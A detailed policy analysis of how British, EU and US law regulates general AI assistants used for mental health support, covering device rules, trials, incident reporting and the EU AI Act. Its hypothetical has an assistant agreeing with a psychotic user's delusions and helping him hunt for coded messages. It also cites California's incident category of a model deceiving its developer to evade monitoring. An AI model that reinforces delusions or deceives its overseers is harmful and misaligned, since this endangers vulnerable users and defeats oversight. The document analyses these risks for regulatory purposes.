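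The model may also respond in ways that fall outside the intended purpose. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* warns that the behaviour of products based on LLMs can shift significantly "through model behaviour alone". An assistant might teach breathing exercises for ten messages and then advise the user to halve their medication, even though Alder has not changed the software or its label. Alder would need to test for such lapses over long conversations and keep testing after launch.

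### Quality management and risk controls

A device maker has to run a quality management system, usually one that follows the international standard ISO 13485. As part of this system, the company documents how it designs the product, chooses suppliers, tests each requirement and deals with faults. A large AI company could do much of this, since it already keeps detailed records of how it trains and evaluates its models.

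Alder would find it harder to trace each requirement to the part of the software that fulfils it. In an ordinary app, an engineer can point to the line of code that displays a crisis number after a particular answer, but in a language model the same behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings that training has adjusted together. Alder could add a conventional program that searches messages for signs of suicide and displays the number, but test results would be Alder's main evidence for everything the model handles alone.

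Hallucination, in which a language model confidently states false information, has a partial remedy. AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, a project in the MHRA's AI Airlock, made the model retrieve information from verified clinical sources before it answered. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) reports that this produced fewer errors than using a general-purpose model alone. Retrieval would help Alder's assistant describe a treatment accurately. It would do less to stop the assistant agreeing with a paranoid user, because that failure comes from misjudging the person rather than missing a fact.

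Human oversight, the usual safeguard in hospitals, is largely absent when someone talks to a chatbot at home. Where people do check an AI system's output, the MHRA found that they may do so less carefully once they are used to it being right. A user who has had fifty sensible replies from Alder's assistant may therefore not question the next one.

Regulators also lack agreed standards for some of the most important behaviour. A company can test whether its chatbot recommends a crisis line, but there is no agreed standard for how often the chatbot should repeat the recommendation after a user refuses. Alder would have to choose a standard and produce the evidence to support it, because none exists yet.

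### Clinical evidence

The Therabot trial, reported in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025), best illustrates what evidence for a purpose-built generative chatbot looks like. The researchers built Therabot by adapting a language model with therapy conversations written by experts. They recruited 210 US adults who had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

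Participants reported their symptoms at the start, after four weeks and after eight. Among those with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.13 points after four weeks with Therabot and 2.63 points on the waiting list. By week eight, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22 points. The difference between the groups was 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations, which is large for a mental health treatment. The Therabot group also improved more on anxiety and on concerns about weight and body shape.

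The widely quoted 51% reduction in depression compares Therabot users with their own starting scores, so it overstates the chatbot's effect. By week eight, people on the waiting list had also improved, by more than half as much as Therabot users. The difference between the groups, 3.71 points, is a better estimate of Therabot's effect. Even that may be too high, because people on a waiting list know they are missing out on treatment and may put off seeking other help. The trial could not show whether Therabot works better than a self-help book, an ordinary conversation or a therapist.

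The study's safety results apply only to a supervised product. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over concerns for participants' safety, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The researchers had also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. A company could not assume the same results if it released the chatbot to the public without that monitoring.

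Comparing a chatbot with another digital treatment is a harder test. In a six-week trial of Limbic Care, a generative AI therapy app, McFadyen and colleagues gave some participants the app and others digital therapy workbooks. Participants used the app more than the workbooks, but overall, anxiety and depression improved about as much in both groups. Frequent use of a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that it works as a treatment.

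Alder could run a similar trial, but it would have to decide what to test. If participants used the whole assistant as they liked, some would discuss panic attacks and others would plan holidays, so their average results would reveal little about treatment. If Alder gave them instructions and a fixed set of exercises, it would be testing something close to a purpose-built therapy chatbot. Alder might also replace the model before the trial finished.

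Smaller tests are harder too, because a language model, unlike a calculator, can give different answers to the same input. It may handle a crisis well on one attempt and badly on the next, so Alder would need to run each test conversation many times and report how often the model fails. To run that many tests, it would probably use simulated patients and have a second AI model grade the replies. An Airlock project that used an LLM to judge synthetic medical reports found limitations in the LLM's judging, and the MHRA concluded that developers need guidance on validating artificial data. Clinicians would still have to check a sample of the grades, though clinicians often disagreed with one another in OpenAI's mental health tests.

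The Commission's research suggests that expectations are rising. Of those who responded, 61% considered the current requirements for clinical evidence insufficient, according to HTN.

### The FDA's advisers and the 2026 discussion paper

On 6 November 2025, the FDA put some of these problems to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, whose advice is not binding. The agency started with the hypothetical prescription product for major depression and asked what would change if it were available without a prescription, made the diagnosis itself or were used by children. The advisers saw a possible benefit for people who cannot get therapy, but wanted clinical evidence, continued monitoring after launch and a plan for users who become suicidal. They were more cautious about uses that involve clinicians less.

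Alder's assistant resembles the most difficult versions of the example because it needs no prescription, it will discuss almost any condition, and a teenager can use it. An opinion that favoured the original prescription product would therefore be little help in deciding whether to approve Alder's.

By the time of the meeting, the FDA's public list of authorised AI-enabled devices had passed 1,200 entries, none of them a generative AI product for mental health. The FDA does not present the list as complete, but it had separately confirmed to the committee that it had authorised no such product, so Alder would have had no authorised generative therapy chatbot to copy. Rejoyn and DaylightRx, which the FDA had authorised for depression and anxiety, deliver structured programmes and do not generate their own replies.

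In 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on regulating devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. It proposed judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported this approach but asked the agency to refine it. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include developers of general AI models, also wanted the FDA to make clear that the framework does not cover software outside the legal definition of a device.

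A general assistant would be hard to place on these axes. It acts largely independently, since no clinician sees the reply before the user does. The consequences of an error range from a poor night's sleep to a death, sometimes within one conversation. If the FDA judged the assistant by its riskiest use, Alder would face strict requirements for everything it offers as treatment. If the FDA judged it by its average use, the requirements might be too weak for the few users in most danger.

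According to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026), ATA Action, a US lobby group for telehealth providers, wanted the FDA to hold manufacturers accountable. It also asked for joint federal and state testing programs and plans that let a company agree on future changes with the regulator in advance.

### Agreeing changes in advance

A company may need new approval before releasing a significant change to a device. This is manageable for an app that changes twice a year, but AI companies update their assistants much more often, and a single model update can alter an assistant's replies on every subject. According to HTN, the Commission considered it increasingly "difficult and impractical" to identify and check all such changes before sale.

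A company could handle updates to an approved chatbot with a predetermined change control plan. In 2022, the US Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such plans. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

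The plan might let Alder replace the model after running 500 test conversations 20 times each. The new model would have to miss no more crises than the old one, and clinicians would have to approve a sample of its replies. Alder would release it to a small share of users first and keep the old version ready in case results got worse.

Such a plan works only if the tests measure the right things. Nepal and colleagues found that newer versions gave up sooner after a refusal, which a company would have missed if it had tested only the first reply to a suicidal user. A plan also cannot cover unforeseen changes or changes that give the product a new purpose. If Alder's next model could analyse a user's voice for signs of depression, Alder would have to go back to the regulator.

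Britain is moving in the same direction. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that draft British legislation on approving devices includes requirements for these plans. The MHRA has also promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices (*Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission*, 2026).

### Regulating one part of the assistant

Alder could also seek approval for one part of its product. The MHRA allows the modules that are medical devices to be regulated separately, as long as the company has evidence that the whole combination is safe. Alder might build a panic module with its own instructions, exercises and crisis procedure, and leave letter-writing and coding outside the device rules. It could then state a narrow purpose for the module and run a trial to test it for that purpose.

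Alder would find it hard to keep mental health conversations in the module. Someone may open the ordinary assistant to draft a letter to their employer, then mention that panic attacks have kept them at home for a month. Alder could send the user to the module, but its software would first have to recognise the problem. If the software is too sensitive, it will keep interrupting people who are merely worried about a deadline, and if it is not sensitive enough, people who need the module will stay in the unregulated assistant. OpenAI loosened this kind of separation in ChatGPT in July 2026.

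If the module shares its model with the rest of the assistant, Alder would have to repeat the medical tests whenever it updated that model, even if only to improve its coding ability. Alder could keep the module on an older version, but users might prefer the newer, unapproved assistant. Separating the module makes its approval feasible but does not protect people who get their support from the rest of the assistant.

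### Staged authorisation

Alder could also start small under staged authorisation, which the Commission proposed and the MHRA compared to British learner drivers' L-plates. According to HTN, the Commission suggested doing this with healthcare providers that can show they are ready to manage AI safely.

The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations in October 2026, but that did not create the scheme. It has committed to "exploring" staged pathways, which it describes as a way for the NHS to use promising tools earlier, and will publish a full timetable by spring 2027. An NHS trust could supervise 200 patients who use a panic module, but not everyone who already talks to a general assistant. To enter such a scheme honestly, Alder would have to restrict a service the public can now use freely, or start with a separate module.

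Utah is running a pilot in which physician oversight of an AI system decreases in stages, though the system is for prescribing rather than therapy. In the pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, a system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician must approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check only a weekly sample. The AI may choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

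This design suits prescribing because each case ends in a decision that a doctor can approve or reject. Acne treatments also carry limited risks, and the short list prevents the worst mistakes. A conversation about panic doesn't end in such a decision, and harm may build up over weeks even if a reviewer would approve each reply.

Alder would also need to review conversations from more users. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. At that rate, a week of conversations from 500 ordinary users would include fewer than one such person on average, and there would be a 47% chance of it including none. People who chose a mental health module would probably be at higher risk, so Alder would see more cases among them, but it would still need thousands of users or deliberate tests to learn how the assistant handles a crisis. The number of conversations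 reviewed is a poor basis for relaxing supervision unless enough of them involve a user at risk.

The FDA has begun a similar pilot, TEMPO, which it announced in December 2025. It lets selected makers of digital devices, including those for behavioural health, supply them to patients before full authorisation while collecting data on the results. The pilot works through a Medicare payment programme in which care providers take responsibility for patients, so it suits a supervised product better than an assistant that anyone can download.

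### The AI in Mental Health Airlock

The MHRA and NICE opened the AI in Mental Health Airlock in Britain on 23 November 2026. It is a regulatory sandbox, in which companies and regulators work through problems with real products under controlled conditions. It extends the AI Airlock, which has worked with 11 innovators since 2024, four in a pilot and seven in a second phase, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock*. Clinicians and people who have had mental health problems will take part alongside the developers.

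Developers can apply to the Airlock until 22 January 2027. According to Business Quarter's *MHRA opens mental health AI testing programme* (2026), taking part does not exempt a product from the device rules, prove that it works or guarantee that the NHS will adopt it. The Airlock is part of an MHRA digital mental health programme that runs until autumn 2028, so any lasting rules based on the Airlock's results may be some way off.

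It is unclear whether a general assistant can join the scheme. The MHRA announced it for "AI-enabled mental health technologies" and neither invited nor excluded ChatGPT and similar products. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 application*, the earlier phase was open to medical devices as defined by British law. If the same condition applied, Alder would have to present its assistant as a device to join, and few companies that deny having made a device would do that.

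The Airlock has some precedent for including a borderline product. Nu, the Numan health coach discussed at the Airlock workshop, was a "simulation candidate" in the second phase, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Cohort*. The mental health Airlock could examine a general assistant in the same way. It could also admit a company like Birch, which sells a therapist built on Alder's model. That would produce useful evidence about the model, but the regulators would also be testing Birch's instructions and safeguards, which people who use Alder's ordinary assistant would not have.

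## How harm is reported and what regulators can do about it

Once a medical device is on sale, regulators rely heavily on incident reports to learn whether it is hurting people. Those reports depend on someone recognising that the product might be a medical device, and few people would think of a general-purpose chatbot that way.

Suppose Maya's brother, who has had psychosis before, talks to Alder's assistant every night for three weeks. He tells it that his neighbours are sending him coded messages, and the assistant agrees and helps him look for more. He stops taking his medication and ends up in hospital. Maya reads some of the conversation on his phone and wants to report it.

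### Where Maya can report it

| | Great Britain | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a relative can report | Yellow Card scheme | National device authority | MedWatch |
| What a device maker must report | Incidents linked to death or a serious deterioration in health | The same, even if the deterioration is temporary | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions likely to cause them |
| Usual deadline for the maker | 15 days | 15 days | 30 days |
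| Deadline in urgent cases | 2 or 10 days | 2 or 10 days | 5 working days |

In Britain, the MHRA runs the Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected problems with medicines and devices from the public and health professionals. The MHRA has edited the scheme's website to make it clearer that people can report problems with digital mental health products there. But official advice directs people to the scheme for regulated products and tells them to look for a CE or UKCA mark. Maya would find neither mark on Alder's assistant, and might conclude that she couldn't report it there.

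If she reports it anyway, her complaint will closely match one of the MHRA's own examples. Its *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) describes updated guidance for manufacturers on serious incidents and mentions AI therapy chatbots "enabling suicidal thoughts or delusions". The maker of a registered therapy chatbot would have to report such a case to the MHRA and investigate it, and the MHRA could then review the maker's findings.

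Under these rules, Alder must report serious incidents only if its assistant is a medical device, whether or not Alder has registered it. If it is a device, Alder is breaking the law by not reporting them. Alder makes the first judgement about whether it is a device, and a company that has not registered its product is unlikely to report incidents to the regulator. Maya's report could prompt the MHRA to look into the question, but one family's experience is weak evidence of what Alder intends its product to do.

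In the US, Maya could fill in the consumer form for MedWatch, the FDA's reporting programme. The form asks for details such as a device's model, lot and serial numbers, which suit an insulin pump better than a chatbot. The FDA does not have to investigate every report. Device manufacturers must look into events that may be reportable, but the US defines a serious injury narrowly, as an injury or illness that is life-threatening, causes permanent impairment or needs treatment to prevent permanent impairment. If Maya's brother recovered fully after two weeks in hospital, a manufacturer could argue that his illness did not qualify.

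The EU's rules would help her more if the assistant were a medical device. When a patient or relative reports a suspected serious incident to a national authority, the authority must make sure the manufacturer knows about it. The manufacturer must then submit a formal report or explain why the incident does not qualify, and the authority can overrule that explanation. The authority cannot use this procedure for a product outside the MDR.

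Maya could also complain to Alder, which can decide for itself what to do. If her brother had died in England, a coroner investigating the death could have sent Alder a report on how to prevent future deaths. A coroner can do this whether or not the chatbot is a medical device, but the report comes too late to help the person who died and does not oblige the company to make changes.

### Why few people report

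Most people in Maya's position would probably never reach a reporting form. In a 2025 study for the MHRA, the research firm Woodnewton held focus groups with 131 adults and 39 teenagers and interviewed 30 professionals, including GPs, therapists and social workers. Few users had heard of Yellow Card, although 59 of the adults had once had a bad reaction to a medicine or device. Without prompting, nobody, including the health professionals, thought of the scheme as a place to report a mental health app.

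Most users said they would not report harm even if they recognised it. They did not know how, expected it to make no difference, or thought it would be too hard while they were unwell. If a professional had given them the product or recommended it, though, they would probably tell that person. People usually find general assistants on their own, so clinicians may be especially unlikely to hear about harm from these products.

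A Yellow Card report also brings no treatment, compensation or other redress, so making one is a lot to ask of a family during a psychiatric emergency. Woodnewton compares it to giving blood, because the benefit goes to other people.

Clinicians could report on a family's behalf, but many do not know that Yellow Card already covers AI-enabled devices, according to *AI in healthcare*, law firm Browne Jacobson's summary of the National Commission's findings. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) notes that respondents to the Commission's call for evidence also complained of underreporting and inconsistent reports.

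Other sources of information about harm are also incomplete. Volunteers run public databases of AI incidents, such as HumanLine and IncidentDatabase, but Reiter (2026) points out in *AI in Healthcare* that most people have never heard of them. Reiter thinks case reports in medical journals are probably more accurate, but someone has to write each one. Clinical trials could record harm systematically, but a 2023 review cited by the MHRA found that only 26% of trials of digital mental health products reported adverse events in their main results paper.

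### Why the new AI incident laws may miss this harm

California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain incidents, whether or not the product is a medical device. These laws cover the companies that make the leading general assistants, but their definitions exclude most of the kind of harm Maya wants to report.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets members of the public as well as developers report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

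- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numerical settings that make it work, or their theft or modification, if this results in death or bodily injury
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

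Nobody stole Alder's model, and the model did not deceive Alder. A "catastrophic risk" must involve death or serious injury to "more than 50 people", or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, a model must also help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. Even if the assistant worsened psychosis in 60 users, these would probably count as 60 separate incidents, and none would involve a weapon or a cyberattack.

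Maya could best argue that this was a "loss of control", since Alder did not want its assistant to encourage delusions. But a model that gives a bad answer in an ordinary conversation is still running where its developer put it, and Alder can change it or switch it off. Her brother's psychosis also may not count as bodily injury.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The legislature's original version set an even higher threshold for harm, "death or serious injury of one hundred or more people". Later amendments brought the definitions close to California's, so the New York law probably wouldn't cover Maya's case either.

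Legislators wrote both laws to give early warning of disasters, and a form that collected every bad conversation could make those warnings easy to miss. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious harm to one person's health, but its reporting duties depend on the kind of AI and the company's role.

### What the data lack

Suppose that people did report, and that the MHRA received 200 reports of worsened psychosis involving Alder's assistant, which has 100 million users, and 20 involving a rival's, which has 1 million. The rival's assistant would have ten times as many reports per user, even though it had fewer in total. To compare products, regulators need to know how many people used each one, and preferably how many used it for their mental health. Companies have the first figure and can estimate the second, but they rarely publish either by country.

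A regulator also needs the full conversation. Maya may have a few screenshots, but they could leave out an earlier message in which the assistant urged her brother to call his psychiatrist. Alder has the full log on its servers unless her brother has deleted it. The log contains his private thoughts, so Alder has good reason not to give it to Maya without his consent, and he may be too ill to consent.

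The log is of limited use unless Alder also records which model wrote each reply. Companies can replace a model without changing the product's name, and the app may choose between several models during a conversation. The assistant's memory of earlier chats and the user's settings can also affect its answers. Without these details, Alder cannot recreate the conditions of the conversation or tell whether a later update has already fixed the fault. Even with them, the model may respond differently when the conversation is repeated.

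Cause is the hardest part to establish. When doctors suspect that a drug has harmed a patient, they ask whether the symptoms began after the first dose, faded when the patient stopped taking it and returned if the patient tried it again. These questions work less well for a chatbot. Psychosis can make someone talk to a chatbot all night, so heavy use may be a symptom as well as a cause. Maya's brother stopped using the chatbot when he went into hospital, but he also restarted his medication there, so his recovery does not show that the chatbot made him ill. No doctor would ask him to use it again to see whether the delusions returned.

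Reading the log can still settle part of the question. If he wrote about coded messages on the first night, the assistant did not give him the idea, though it may have strengthened it. If the assistant suggested that he stop his medication, the case against it is much stronger. A regulator does not need to prove what caused one person's illness before asking a company to fix such replies.

### What regulators can do to an unregistered device

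If a regulator decides that a general assistant is an unregistered medical device, it has a range of powers.

| Action | MHRA | EU national authorities | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get information | Information notice | Document requests and unannounced inspections | Letters asking for an explanation, and inspections |
| Demand compliance | Compliance notice | Deadline for putting the breach right | Warning letter |
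| Restrict supply | Suspension or safety notice | Restriction or ban | Seizure or injunction through the courts |
| Remove or correct the product | Recall | Withdrawal or recall | Recall request, or an order if serious harm is likely |
| Punish the company | Prosecution, which can lead to a fine | Penalties under national law | Civil penalties or prosecution |

In a warning letter, the FDA tells a company which rules it thinks the company has broken and asks for a plan to correct the violations, usually within 15 working days. The letter does not impose a fine or a ban, but the FDA publishes it, which can alert customers and investors.

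"Recall" is a misleading word for software that runs on a company's own servers. Under FDA rules, a recall can mean correcting a product as well as removing it, so Alder might comply by changing the model for all users overnight. That would be far quicker than replacing a faulty implant, but a hurried change could introduce new faults. A company could also respond to a regulator by deleting its health claims or blocking some conversations, which might take the product outside device law without anyone testing whether it was safe.

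The FDA has used its milder powers against software companies that denied or overlooked that their products were medical devices. In 2013, it wrote to Biosense Technologies, whose uChek app read urine test strips through a phone camera, asking why the company had not sought clearance. In July 2025, it sent a warning letter to Whoop, which sold a wristband that estimated blood pressure. Whoop called the feature a wellness tool, but the FDA said that estimating blood pressure was inherently linked to diagnosing disease. Six months later, the agency issued new wellness guidance that allowed some features of this kind.

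Both products had a specific function that the FDA could compare with existing devices, but a general assistant has no such function. Its maker could also afford a long court case about intended use. If the FDA lost, it would have a harder time acting against the next company.

As of early December 2026, no device regulator in the UK, the EU or the US appears to have publicly used any of these powers against a general assistant over its mental health use. Regulators may have asked questions in private, since they do not publish all their correspondence. The FTC and private litigants have been more active, but under other laws.

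### The National Commission's proposals

Britain may strengthen reporting and enforcement. In research for the National Commission, 65% of respondents wanted more done on post-market surveillance, according to HTN. The Commission recommended improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, more regular performance reports on AI-enabled devices, and processes for manufacturers to report emerging risks or declining performance. Such reporting by manufacturers would suit chatbots, because an update can make a model worse at handling delusions before anyone is harmed.

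The Commission also wants the public to be able to search safety information about a particular AI device, including adverse incidents, as the MHRA announced in September. Healthcare providers and the public could also hear about possible safety problems sooner. A searchable list would help Maya see whether other families had reported the same thing, but a count of incidents that doesn't account for how many people use each product would make the most popular one look the most dangerous.

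Coates (2026) reports in *Tougher UK penalties proposed for AI health firms over safety breaches* on a proposal to let the MHRA impose financial penalties on manufacturers that break the law and put patients at risk. At present, the MHRA usually has to prosecute a company to have it fined. The Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 already provides for civil penalties, so the government may be able to build on that scheme. A penalty the MHRA can impose itself would be a more credible threat, but it would have to be large to matter to a company the size of OpenAI.

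The government has not yet carried out most of these recommendations. They also mainly concern medical devices, so they would do little for Maya if Alder's assistant is not one. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare knew that consumer products were a problem. Its *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes* list "post-market oversight of direct-to-consumer AI systems" among the four main topics discussed.

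The Woodnewton study suggests a more practical way to collect reports. Participants wanted a single channel for good and bad feedback, with a link to Yellow Card for serious problems, and suggested that apps check in with users occasionally. Some would let AI monitor for worrying patterns of use, but others had reservations. In a general assistant, a report button could attach the model version automatically and, if the user agreed, the conversation. Maya would still need a way to report from outside her brother's account, because he is unlikely to press the button himself if he believes the assistant is helping him uncover a plot.

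## What the EU AI Act requires of general chatbots

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules have been taking effect in stages. It regulates AI systems, such as ChatGPT, and separately the general-purpose AI models they run on. A general assistant faces the Act's strict product requirements if it is high-risk, which for a mental health chatbot usually means it is a medical device. The company that makes the underlying model has duties regardless of how people use the model. A few other rules, such as a ban on harmful manipulation, apply to almost any chatbot.

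### When a chatbot is high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if certain EU product safety laws cover it and require an outside body to check it. The MDR is one of those laws, and it requires a notified body to check devices in Class IIa or above. A chatbot in one of those classes is therefore high-risk, as *Reaching the last mile?* notes. Its maker's duties include managing risks, controlling the quality of training data, keeping automatic logs and making human oversight possible.

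Because Article 6 relies on the MDR, it also uses the MDR's test of intended purpose, so Alder's assistant does not become high-risk just because people use it as a therapist. *Doctor Chatbot* (Hauglid and Mahler, 2023) identified this gap while the Act was still a proposal, using therapeutic chatbots as a case study. Legislators were then considering applying the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems that people could use in high-risk ways, unless the provider's instructions excluded all such uses. They instead created separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models.

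The Act also lists some uses, such as recruitment and law enforcement, as high-risk whether or not product safety law covers them. The list does not include therapy or emotional support. It includes emotion recognition, but only from biometric data, so it could cover an assistant designed to infer a user's mood from their voice but not one that infers it only from typed messages.

Some lawyers think the Act's high-risk rules cover more general chatbots than they appear to. *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI*, by the Austrian law firm DORDA, argues that a chatbot that analyses symptoms, suggests diagnoses or performs triage is a medical device however its maker markets it. This reading would make most general assistants high-risk, but it is hard to reconcile with the MDR's definition of intended purpose. *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Life Institute, argues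 more cautiously that the MDR does not rule out treating a general assistant as a device, since a device can have non-medical purposes as well as a medical one.

### What has been postponed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules for medical devices by a year, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from | Applies to a general assistant? |
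|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and exploitation (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties on model providers (Articles 53 and 55) | 2 August 2025 | Yes, through its model |
| Telling users that they are talking to AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Commission's power to enforce the model duties | 2 August 2026 | Yes, through its model |
| High-risk rules for medical devices (Article 6) | 2 August 2028 | Only if it is a device that needs a notified body |

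Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Even in 2028, a high-risk system already on the market will not have to comply until its design changes significantly. A scanner could stay exempt for years, but a chatbot whose maker keeps replacing the model probably would not.

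Medical devices are still subject to the Act's main requirements after the amendments. The Act divides product safety laws into two groups. Products in Section A, including medical devices, must meet the high-risk requirements as well as their own sector's rules. For high-risk products in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and the EU writes AI requirements into the sector's own law instead. In July, legislators moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. They also told the Commission to specify, by August 2027, which of the Act's requirements can be limited because laws such as the MDR already give equivalent protection. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, this should reduce duplicate obligations.

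The Commission's separate December 2025 proposal to revise the MDR would go further and move medical devices to Section B. Birch Therapist, which the start-up Birch built on Alder's model, would then fall mainly under device law. Read literally, the Act would no longer require Birch to tell users that they are talking to AI, although Alder would still have to tell users of its general assistant.

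### The duties of a model's provider

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data (Article 53). These duties do little to protect someone in a mental health crisis.

Article 55, which is more relevant, applies to models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. According to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and ensure cybersecurity. They must also report serious incidents.

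The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify and analyse the model's systemic risks, decide whether they are acceptable and reduce any that are not. Following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act.

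### Whether harm to mental health is a systemic risk

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Capabilities are "high-impact" if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

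Under the code, signatories always have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also have to list other possible risks and decide which are systemic. The code's examples for this list include "public mental health". A signatory therefore has to consider mental health, but has to analyse and reduce the risk only if it concludes that the risk is systemic.

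The experts who led the drafting favour a narrow reading of the definition. In a statement published alongside the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they ask the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Under this narrow reading, a company could argue that the risk of reinforcing delusions is not specific to the frontier, because chatbots did this well before today's most advanced models existed.

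There is also a case for a broader reading. Naming public mental health would have served little purpose if it could never qualify. Under the code, a model's reach can contribute to systemic risk, and hundreds of millions of people use the leading assistants. The code also directs signatories to resolve doubts about the list by considering how likely and severe the harm is. More capable models may also be more persuasive, which would tie at least part of the risk to their capabilities.

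The narrow reading fits the words "specific to" better. Companies would have a stronger case for excluding harms that weaker models cause just as easily than for excluding harms that grow as models become more persuasive. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, Article 55 is an uncertain basis for requiring a company to test how its model responds to delusions.

The code's lists of risks do not mention emotional reliance. A regulator could treat it as a risk to public mental health, or possibly as harmful manipulation, which the code describes as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". But the code means manipulation that targets large populations or important decision-makers, and an assistant that agrees with one man's belief that his neighbours are sending coded messages does not obviously fit that description. The argument for manipulation would be stronger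 if a company had trained its assistant to discourage millions of lonely users from ending conversations.

### Reporting serious harm

The duty to report incidents covers harm to individuals more clearly. Under the code, a signatory must report to the AI Office if its model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to "serious harm to a person's health (mental and/or physical)". The signatory has 15 days to report after learning of the model's involvement, or 10 if someone died. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough to require a report.

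If Maya's brother lived in the EU and Alder had signed the code, his hospital stay for psychosis would probably qualify, whether or not the assistant was a medical device. Alder would have to identify the model and describe the chain of events in its first report. In later reports, it would have to analyse the cause, including the user's messages and the model's outputs. These reports would contain much of the information that device regulators would struggle to get about a general assistant.

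Signatories also have to look for incidents in sources such as news stories, social media and research papers, and tell users about any direct channels for reporting harm. But the company is still the first to judge whether its model contributed. The Future of Life Institute interprets the duty as covering harm attributable to the model rather than to the system built around it. Alder might therefore blame the assistant's memory feature, which kept supplying the model with the brother's suspicions. That would be a weak excuse if the model's own replies encouraged him, since the code covers indirect involvement.

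### The bans on manipulation and exploitation

Among other practices, Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" to distort behaviour in a way that meets the same harm test.

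Both bans apply regardless of the product's intended purpose. A system can violate them if distorting behaviour is either its "objective" or its "effect", so a company cannot avoid them by saying it never meant its assistant to be a therapist. In guidelines quoted by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot for people with mental disabilities that exploits their limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products. The guidelines also make providers of general-purpose systems responsible for not releasing ones that are reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way.

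Maya could argue that her brother's psychosis is a disability, that the assistant distorted his behaviour by encouraging his delusions, and that he came to serious harm when he stopped his medication. The Act's reference to "effect" helps her show that his behaviour was distorted, but she would also have to show that the assistant exploited his illness, which would be difficult. Alder would answer that its assistant is too agreeable with everyone and did not take advantage of his psychosis in particular.

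The ban on exploitation also leaves out some vulnerable people. Someone who is lonely after a divorce may be easy to influence without being disabled, very young or old, or in the kind of social or economic difficulty the Act covers. If a chatbot made that person feel guilty for logging off, the ban on manipulation might fit better, but a regulator would have to show a manipulative technique and significant harm. Article 5 is therefore better suited to a chatbot that pressures users than to one that gives poor support.

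### Telling users that they are talking to AI

Under Article 50, a company must design a chatbot so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. If the chatbot is meant to interact with people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, the company must consider their needs.

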